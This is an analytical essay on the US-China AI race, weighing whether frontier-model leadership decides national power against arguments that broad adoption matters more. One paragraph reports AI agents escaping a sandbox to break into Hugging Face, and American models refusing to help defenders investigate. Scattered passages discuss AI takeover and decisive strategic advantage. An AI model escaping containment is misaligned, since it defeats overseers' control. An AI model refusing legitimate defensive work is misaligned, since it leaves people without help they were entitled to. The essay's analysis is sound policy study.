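# The US-China AI race and national power: does leading on frontier models decide it?

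## What the AI race claim says

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and many politicians and technology executives describe the two countries as running a race. They believe the country with the best AI models will become richer, safer and more influential in world affairs, while the other falls behind. The idea took hold between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it now influences arguments about regulation, chip sales and military spending. It combines several claims, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people responding to different ones.

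The US government adopted the idea as official policy in July 2025. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then President Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, opened the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They wrote that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set the world's technical standards and gain both economically and militarily. They compared the contest to the space race and called victory imperative for America and its allies. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read them as treating AI dominance as a foundation of American national security. A day after the launch, the White House issued a press release of industry praise, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Jensen Huang, head of the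 chip company Nvidia, called Trump America's unique advantage.

When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown the day before, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

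Others in Congress talk the same way. Babin, the chairman of the House science committee, wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that American leadership "isn't guaranteed". Quaggin reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026) that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worry about China eroding the lead. All three are Republicans, but both parties supported keeping the lead at a June hearing that Quaggin described in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026).

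### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model leaves the frontier once enough better ones appear, and a country that stops improving its models loses its place as others advance. A *near-frontier model* matches what frontier models could do some months earlier. The *lag* is the number of months between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. It doesn't directly measure the gap in ability, because a six-month lag means a much larger gap when models are improving quickly than when they are not.

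*Compute* is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Training and running use the same chips, so a country short of compute might train an excellent model but be unable to serve it to many users. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad.

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A company can keep these on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. If it publishes them, the result is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The White House likes such models partly because many businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor.

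*China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) gives an example of the difference this makes. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that two programs it had set to practise hacking on a supposedly sealed computer had got out and broken into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff tried to reconstruct the attack with the most advanced American models, but the models refused, because training a model not to help with a break-in can also stop it from investigating one. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on machines they controlled.

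*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights, so keeping a model closed gives it only limited protection from anyone who can buy its answers.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who think the race has an end usually say it ends when someone builds one of these. There is no agreed test for whether someone has built either one.

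*National power*, finally, is the ability to get results through economic, military and political means. A model is a resource, like an oil field or a shipyard, and it adds to a country's power only if the country can use it to produce more, win or deter a war, or persuade other governments. A model's contribution may be quite direct. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models, along with chips and data centres, as "new instruments of American influence" because Washington can grant or refuse access to them. More often it depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and the armed forces.

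### Three kinds of race

The word "race" covers at least three different situations, and speakers slide between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

In an arms race, two states build up weapons against each other, each responding to what the other has bought. The race has no natural end, and both sides may end up poorer and no safer. The comparison fits AI only partly. Armed forces want AI, but companies build most of it and sell it to other companies and the public, and models can't be counted the way missiles in silos can.

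A contest with a finish line is different, because arriving first is what matters and coming second may be worth very little. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" assumes something like this, and so does the comparison with the space race, where the finish line was the Moon. For AI the line might be AGI, or it might be the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that no follower can catch up. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, makes the second argument in a podcast interview that Thiessen (2026) quotes at length in *The AI danger that matters most?*. Brose warns that AI can improve so fast that once a country has fallen behind "it's impossible for you to ever catch up". Thiessen argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have closed the gap by building missiles faster, whereas each generation of AI becomes the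 tool for building the next. A lead that rivals could not close would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, large enough to let its holder dominate them all, possibly for good. Oddly, Thiessen still calls this an arms race, although by his own account the nuclear arms race gave a country that fell behind time to catch up.

Ordinary commercial competition, as in cars or phones, has no end point. This year's leader may fall behind next year, both sides can make money, and a country whose own firms trail can still benefit by buying the better product.

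A six-month lag could decide everything if the race has a real finish line and it is close. In commercial competition, the follower would lose some sales. In an arms race, the effect depends on whether the newer model gets into working weapons within those six months, which may well not happen given how armies buy things. So people can agree about how far China trails and still disagree about whether it matters, because they have different races in mind.

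### Four claims in one

The strong version of the race claim, on which leadership in frontier models decides national power, needs more than a lead. It has four parts:

1. The United States and China are pursuing the same goal.
2. A country that leads in frontier models can keep its lead.
3. That lead turns into military and economic power.
4. A country without a frontier model cannot make up for the lack by other means.

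The shared goal makes the contest a race, but whether leading decides national power depends on whether the lead lasts, turns into power and has no substitute. If an American lead met those conditions, every other country would be at a disadvantage even if China lost interest in frontier models and nobody was racing. Both countries might also be pursuing the same goal and be wrong about what it will get them.

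People accept some of these claims and reject others. Cain accepts that there is a race but doubts that the American lead is safe, since America rents out the best models with rules attached while China gives away models that are, in his words, "almost as good". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also accepts that the countries are competing but questions whether they share a goal, because constraints on Chinese industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other lines. Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman took up the same doubt in a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, where they discussed why the two countries have chosen different strategies. One could agree with all of this and still expect the American lead in frontier models to last and bring benefits.

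Even the White House's Action Plan gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI models translates into national power. The plan calls for America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but two pages later it identifies the bottleneck as "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations, and describes healthcare as especially slow. If that is right, a better model does little for a hospital that has not started using the existing ones. The plan's sentence about who will reap the benefits also refers to the largest ecosystem, which need not be the one with the best model. The officials still use the language of a race, but their position is more mixed than the title "Winning the Race" suggests.

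Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the world's most powerful models. How much that should worry an ally with no frontier model of its own depends on the fourth part of the claim. A government can accept being refused if it thinks a downloaded near-frontier model is good enough for most purposes, but if it thinks only a frontier model will do, it has to build one or depend on Washington's goodwill. In either case, it could believe that the lead makes the United States much stronger.

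The strong version requires all three parts about power to be true. Someone who gives each part a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give only about a 34% chance to all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The parts are probably not independent, though. If AI comes to speed up its own development, as Thiessen expects, a lasting lead, a large payoff and the lack of any substitute all become more likely together, and 34% is too low. A person's view of self-improving AI can therefore determine most of their view of the three parts. Without that assumption, each part needs its own evidence.

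### The idea from 2017 to 2021

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The full text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is more defensive than that target suggests. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition", says other developed countries were already building national strategies around it, and acknowledges that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

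Abroad, the plan's ambition drew more attention than its admissions. The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an early account in English, presented the plan as a bid for "first-mover advantage" and world leadership. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* recalls that governments and markets took notice. The plan's translators, however, disagreed about what it amounted to. One reading was that it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot"; another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world", a line people still repeat.

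A year later the idea reached a general readership through *AI Superpowers* (2018), by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had held executive posts at Apple and Microsoft. Lee expected China to do very well. He argued that progress in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, now depended more on brute force than on invention, which suited a country with many engineers. He also pointed to Chinese firms' looser data rules, more aggressive start-up culture and state backing. "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia," he wrote. Senator Mark Warner chose the book for *Politico*'s reading list that year. In *Foreign Affairs*, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding criticized it for zero-sum thinking, for overrating state investment that often disappointed, and for assuming that Chinese data would be useful for everything.

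The US-China AI race predates the frontier models that the two countries are now said to be racing to build. Such models hardly come into Lee's argument, which held that China's data, engineers and ambitious companies gave it an advantage in applying AI. The State Council, similarly, named voice and visual recognition as technologies in which China already led the world.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 through the annual defence authorisation act. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair, according to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Is Critical to National Security* (2021). The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. In a passage quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI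 for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, the commissioners warned that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They thought China could take the lead within a decade.

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", that China was already a peer in many areas, and that "we must win the AI competition". They wanted $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment. They also wanted perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, because a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and thought a shortage of skilled people was the government's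 biggest obstacle.

The letter contains most of the four-part claim. Schmidt and Work took China's ambition to overtake the United States at face value, and they expected AI to matter enormously in war. They worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, which is close to saying that everyone else would go without. Yet they also described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which is hard to reconcile with a lasting lead.

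The commission also did not want a complete break with China. Klein, covering the report for the *South China Morning Post*, stressed its view that the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* was much more hostile. It said the report reinforced what senior policymakers in both parties already believed, and noted that the national press had paid the report little attention.

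## The case that frontier leadership decides national power

AI companies and their former employees have done more than governments to explain why the best models might matter so much. The fullest recent attempt is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip exports. The timing was no coincidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic sells frontier models and stands to gain from some of its proposals, but its argument could still be right.

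According to an older and more extreme argument, whoever first builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Anthropic's paper does not go that far, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come close in his own essays.

### From chips to rules

The argument starts with compute. Models have improved for more than a decade as developers used more of it, and Anthropic attributes most of those gains to compute alone. Talent, data and better algorithms matter too, but the company thinks none of them helps a developer who is short of chips. China has talent, data and cheap energy, but it can't make enough chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study which found that tighter export controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

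Anthropic argues that the developer with more chips will also find more ways to use them efficiently, because finding such methods takes experiments and experiments take compute. This is its response to the idea that scarcity might push Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. Frontier models then begin to do some of the research and help build their successors. In the company's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and from there into a durable lead. The argument depends heavily on this feedback loop, because without it more chips would give America a steady lead rather than a growing one.

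Yet Anthropic puts the American lead at only "at least several months". It attributes this to Chinese labs smuggling chips, renting American ones in data centres outside China and distilling American models on a large scale. On this account, the gap is small because enforcement is weak, so it isn't evidence against the importance of compute. The explanation is convenient, since a large lead and a small one would both support tighter controls. But it can be tested, because the gap should widen if Washington closes those routes.

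Anthropic expects a country ahead in AI to pull ahead in most technologies that matter for national security, because advanced models would shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and new materials. It expects armed forces to benefit even sooner. Once a model can choose targets, find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy that ability in "weeks, not years". Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

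"Weeks" is believable for hacking, which depends mostly on the model. It is much harder to believe for drones, which take time to build, test and supply. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese army already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Those models are near-frontier at best, so an army can get military value from AI without leading in it.

Finally, the company expects the leader's political system to shape the rules. Other countries want to buy the best AI and ally with whoever makes it, and scientists want to work on it. That gives the leader a coalition large enough to set norms for everyone, and the coalition enlarges the market for the leader's AI.

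### Two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington closes the loopholes, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. When an American lab makes a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, while Chinese firms find customers only in a small group of autocracies. American networks are harder to break into, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

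In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has pushed AI quickly into its industry, government and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones, using older chips and models that are second-tier but cheap and good enough. Chinese military hackers have got into more of the infrastructure that other countries depend on.

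America still has the better models in this second world. Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the detailed scenario Chinese models remain slightly less capable, and the balance of power shifts towards China anyway because it puts its models to use faster. Leading on frontier models therefore does not decide national power in the outcome Anthropic warns against. The company could answer that a lead of 12 to 24 months would outweigh faster adoption, even if a lead of a few months wouldn't. That may be true, but the claim then depends on the size of the lead, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how large a lead must be to outweigh other factors.

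The paper is open about this. It divides the competition into four fronts:

1. Intelligence: who develops the most capable models.
2. Domestic adoption: who puts AI to use most effectively in business and government.
3. Global distribution: whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
4. Resilience: who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects model capabilities to cause the largest geopolitical changes and to drive sales and adoption. But it adds that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", and that China could make up for less capable models by integrating AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

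It also objects to the word "race", because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. This is slightly at odds with its references to "locking in" a lead and to 2026 as a possible "breakaway opportunity". The two views are compatible if a lead could become very hard to reverse without ending the contest. Still, the paper's urgency comes from the belief that the chance to secure the lead will soon pass.

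### Why democracies should have the lead

Anthropic was calling for democracies to stay ahead well before the 2028 paper, for instance in its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit. Its main reason is the risk of repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and they can find only so many people, who will agree to do only so much. AI could do much of that work without objecting. China is the only autocracy with well-funded labs near the frontier, so the argument applies mostly to China.

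Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), described the tools that worry him most: armies of autonomous drones, surveillance that can make sense of every electronic message, personalised propaganda, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He had earlier proposed a remedy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). As *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes it, a coalition of democracies would use its lead to win over more and more of the world, then offer its remaining adversaries a share in the benefits of AI if they stopped competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

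A lead over China would not obviously help people inside China, though. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, as Anthropic stresses. Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario, China would be only two years behind in 2028, with models about as good as the best of 2026. Those would probably be good enough to read its citizens' messages. Amodei concedes that several rival powers could each repress their own populations even if none could conquer the others. A democratic lead is therefore easier to justify as a way to protect other countries than as a way to prevent repression in China.

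Amodei doesn't trust democracies unconditionally. He would let them use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate. He also lists AI companies, by implication including his own, among the actors who might abuse the technology.

The second reason for wanting a lead is safety. Anthropic worries that if the two countries are nearly level, companies will release models without proper testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A comfortable lead would leave time for caution, but the leader would have to be willing to let its lead shrink. A government that thinks every month could decide the future of the world may refuse to do that.

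### The first to superintelligence

The more extreme argument was first made about machines and only later applied to countries. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better successor until humans were far behind. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with popularising the idea in the 1990s.

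In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" and asked whether a single AI project might get one. As Katja Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, and on the speed of the "takeoff" to superintelligence. For some past technologies, the gap was between a few months and a few years. A gap of a few months hardly matters if takeoff lasts for decades, but if it lasts for weeks, the leader may finish before the runner-up has properly started.

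In an objection he contributed to Grace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a clever invention still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Grace added that even AI more capable than all of humanity might not give anyone dominance if different people controlled different copies of it. That is roughly the situation when a company sells the public access to its model.

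Christiano's figure looks very different for a country. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would only have to triple its economy to match everyone else combined. If AI sustained growth of 10–20% a year, as Amodei has suggested it might, matching them would take six to twelve years, assuming the rest of the world didn't grow. So anyone who thinks a lead of months could be decisive must be thinking mainly of weapons and hacking.

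Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working on military technology day and night. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

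Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could probably defeat those too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. Amodei is less sure. He can imagine AI finding submarines or attacking the satellites that detect launches, but admits, "Maybe these things aren't feasible". Still, he thinks the stakes are too high to assume they aren't. Neither gives an engineering case that any of this would work, and a government considering a first strike would need to be very confident that it would.

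### How a short lead could be enough

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on arithmetic that he leaves mostly implicit. If AI speeds up military technology, the leader's weapons are ahead by about the length of its lead multiplied by the speed-up. He expects a century of progress in under a decade, which is at least 10 times the usual pace, so a lead of two or three years would match the 20-to-30-year technology gap in the Gulf War. At 10 times the usual pace, a six-month lead would equal only five years of ordinary progress. For six months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as usual.

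He does say "mere months" could be decisive, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI improves itself so fast that it goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in a few months. The leader might then be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone, before building many new weapons.

But speed alone does not make an advantage permanent. If the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, it will reach each level six months after the leader and catch up once progress slows. For the advantage to last, either the lag has to grow or the leader has to act against the follower while it is still ahead.

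People who expect a permanent advantage usually rely on faster AI research, interference with rivals, or both. Anthropic's feedback loop is a reason to expect a growing lag, since a developer with more chips can run more automated researchers. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) similarly says that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" if China couldn't get millions of chips, though he called this only a possibility. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that a country far enough ahead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it built up its economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the winner might forcibly stop every other AI programme. Using a research lead this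 way would require a president to decide to attack or threaten a nuclear power.

Amadori and colleagues quote an old Anthropic pitch to investors, in which the company said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In May 2026 Anthropic described Chinese labs as "not far behind", and there was no sign by then that the leaders had an uncatchable lead. The prediction could still come true, since the later cycles have only just begun, and Anthropic would blame smuggling and distillation for the narrow gap.

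### Who comes closest to saying that only models matter

Hardly any serious writer says outright that leading on frontier models decides national power. Aschenbrenner probably comes closest. He thinks a country can compensate elsewhere for falling behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles, but that with superintelligence "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Even he gives a large role to electricity, factories and security against spies. He also disagrees with Anthropic about the bottleneck. In 2024 he thought China could probably make adequate chips, and that the largest training clusters would depend more on industrial mobilisation, at which China excels.

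Amodei's view is almost as strong as his. If one country's armed forces had a "country of geniuses" in a data centre and no other country did, he writes, the result would be "similar to a war between humans and mice". He argues that drones, cyber defences and other countermeasures would work only if comparably powerful AI supported them. Fortune (2026) highlighted his warning that such a system might be the most serious national security threat in a century. In his earlier DeepSeek essay, however, he expected other factors to decide the outcome if US and Chinese models were equally good. He predicted that China might then take a commanding lead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base.

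Others accept that superintelligence would be overwhelming without concluding that America should race to get it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), co-written by the same Eric Schmidt who chaired the national security commission, compares a country that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the first part of the strategy is deterrence because, as CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, rivals would have reason to fear a state that built superintelligence whether or not it kept control of the technology. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that smaller AI powers may never catch up if development stays enormously expensive and AI learns to improve itself quickly, but that superintelligence "is not a given".

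### What has to be true

Anthropic's version of the case needs most of the following to hold:

1. China is trying to reach the frontier, or will try once its leaders see what frontier models can do.
2. Compute limits Chinese developers, and they stay close mainly through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If the gap stays at a few months after Washington closes those routes, this is wrong.
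3. AI speeds up AI research, and the leader keeps most of the benefit. If new methods leak quickly, or if something other than research talent and compute holds progress back, followers can keep up.
4. Armed forces, spies and companies can put a new capability to use before the follower has it too.
5. A better model brings more growth and more customers than a slightly worse one that is cheaper or more widely used.
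6. Countries without a frontier model can't get most of the same benefits from a near-frontier or open-weight one.

The argument from decisive strategic advantage depends on further assumptions. Superintelligence has to be achievable fairly soon. AI progress has to be fast enough for the existing lead to amount to decades of ordinary progress in military technology, and the resulting weapons have to work against a country with nuclear missiles. The leader's government has to control what private companies have built and be willing to use it before the follower catches up. The people in charge also have to keep control of the superintelligence. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage to take over the world, in which case the first country to build one might not win.

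## The case that wide use of AI matters more than the best model

Anthropic warns of a future in which America still has the best models in 2028 but loses ground because China puts slightly worse ones to work faster. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks technology has shifted power between countries in much this way since the eighteenth century. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a technology through its whole economy gains the most from it, whoever invented it, and that spreading it takes decades.

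### From leading industries to general-purpose technologies

Ding is arguing against the older leading-sector theory, which holds that each era has a few new industries that grow much faster than the rest, such as textiles in the first industrial revolution and chemicals in the second. In this theory, the country that dominates those industries earns near-monopoly profits and pulls ahead of its rivals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary, in which great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Drezner has since moved some way towards Ding, agreeing in a roundtable on the book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), that scholars had paid leading sectors too much attention.

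Ding thinks AI is better understood as a *general-purpose technology*, one that changes how many industries work, than as a leading sector. He defines such a technology as one that has a lot of room for improvement, has a wide range of uses, and makes other technologies more productive. If AI is instead today's leading sector, a country should stay in front and stop its inventions from leaking, which is roughly what the race claim recommends.

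Wide use of a technology might matter more than leadership because modest gains across much of the economy can add more to output than a large gain in one small industry. If an industry makes up 3% of an economy and doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 3%. A technology that makes workers only 10% more productive, but in industries that make up 60% of the economy, adds about 6%. The gains from wide use may also last longer. Electric motors kept leading to new products and new ways to organise a factory, whereas a better tool for one task raises growth only until everyone has it.

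Ding argues that some countries spread a technology faster because they have better skill infrastructure, his term for the education and training that produce large numbers of engineers able to apply it. A few brilliant inventors cannot replace these engineers. The form of the training changes with the era, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to university degrees in computer science.

As Wellisz (2024) describes the theory in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, broad adoption drives long-run growth, and growth determines which nations rise. The theory is relevant to how much a lag matters in ordinary economic competition. A follower six months behind has lost less than 2% of the time AI takes to spread if that takes 30 years, but 10% if it takes five. Because the theory is about economic power, it has little bearing on Aschenbrenner's fear of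 a superintelligence that could disarm a rival within months.

### Britain, America and Japan

Britain led in textiles and steam, so its rise in the first industrial revolution fits the older theory as well as Ding's and does little to show which is right. Ding plausibly attributes Britain's success to the spread of machinery across many industries. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, so British firms could find people to install and adapt machines.

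The second industrial revolution is stronger evidence. Germany had the celebrated chemists and the leading chemical industry, but America overtook Britain. Ding credits machine tools and the "American system" of making goods from interchangeable parts. Machine tools could cut metal precisely enough that any copy of a part would fit, so factories of all kinds had much less filing and fitting to do by hand. Wei and Solingen note in the roundtable that even in chemistry, America gained by applying basic processes across many industries.

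Japan is Ding's best case because the older leading-sector theory wrongly predicted that it would overtake the United States. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, so the gains came after a delay, as Ding's theory predicts.

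David Kang, another reviewer, has a simpler explanation: Japan had far too few people to match America. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's. Ding replies that it was about half, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached around 85% of America's GDP per head and 71% of its total GDP. These figures are inconsistent, because half the population with 85% of the GDP per head would have about 43% of the total GDP. The 71% presumably uses market exchange rates, and the strong yen inflated Japan's GDP in dollars. Japan was probably further from overtaking America than Ding suggests.

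Even so, population doesn't explain why Japan stopped catching up in output per head, which is closer to what Ding wants to explain. Kang also suggests that Japan refused to reform its economy, which might explain it. By his figures, the economy grew by just 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. Slow computerisation could have been one symptom of that wider problem. Population also can't be the only factor in general, because Britain industrialised ahead of France with far fewer people.

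Three cases is a small sample, and in each the winner differed from its rivals in many ways besides its engineers. Ding also compares software skills and computerisation statistically across a larger set of countries, which helps to show that such skills are associated with adoption. The comparison doesn't show that adoption changes which country is most powerful, because such changes have been too rare to test statistically.

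Drezner also objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy. Ding answers that researchers have found early signs, such as how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is weaker for AI, which already has uses in most industries. Wei and Solingen's criticism is harder to answer. They want Ding to specify in advance which institutions spread technology well, because otherwise he can always credit the winner's institutions afterwards. Ding concedes that he hasn't done this, though he suspects that decentralised systems adapt better.

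### Why adoption is slower than invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached similar conclusions from studying AI itself. Their long essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. They expect AI to do the same, but slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the steps they have in mind:

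1. Researchers invent something, such as a new way to train models.
2. Companies build products around it.
3. People and firms choose to use those products and learn how.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

Each step depends on the one before, but later steps also help improve earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use their products. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years on real roads, and Second Thoughts traces Waymo's road testing back two decades.

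Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, even though companies can now release one to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Most American doctors said in a 2024 survey that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. In slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

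They argue that better models won't necessarily change this, because AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. If a task takes up a fifth of the time in a process and AI makes it instant, output can rise by at most 25%, however good the model is. The remaining steps may depend on regulators, courts or other people's consent. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. In law, faster drafting may just lead both sides to draft more.

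Prospect cites radiology as support, but the example is better evidence that AI replaces people slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Nine years later the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists. A hospital that uses 250 models has adopted AI rather thoroughly, and a country full of such hospitals would do well by Ding's standard.

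Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument even to AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that industries would still need many complementary innovations before AGI made them more productive, and that people confuse what AI can do with the power it has. They reject the idea, held by politicians, that the race has a finish line.

### The same theory, opposite forecasts

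Ding expects the importance of wide use to benefit America. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its capacity to spread technology. He said its publications and patents were impressive, but it trailed in software engineering skills and in how many firms used digital tools. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he called the competition a "diffusion marathon" and proposed a national strategy for it. He thinks Washington worries too much about leaks and harms itself by turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

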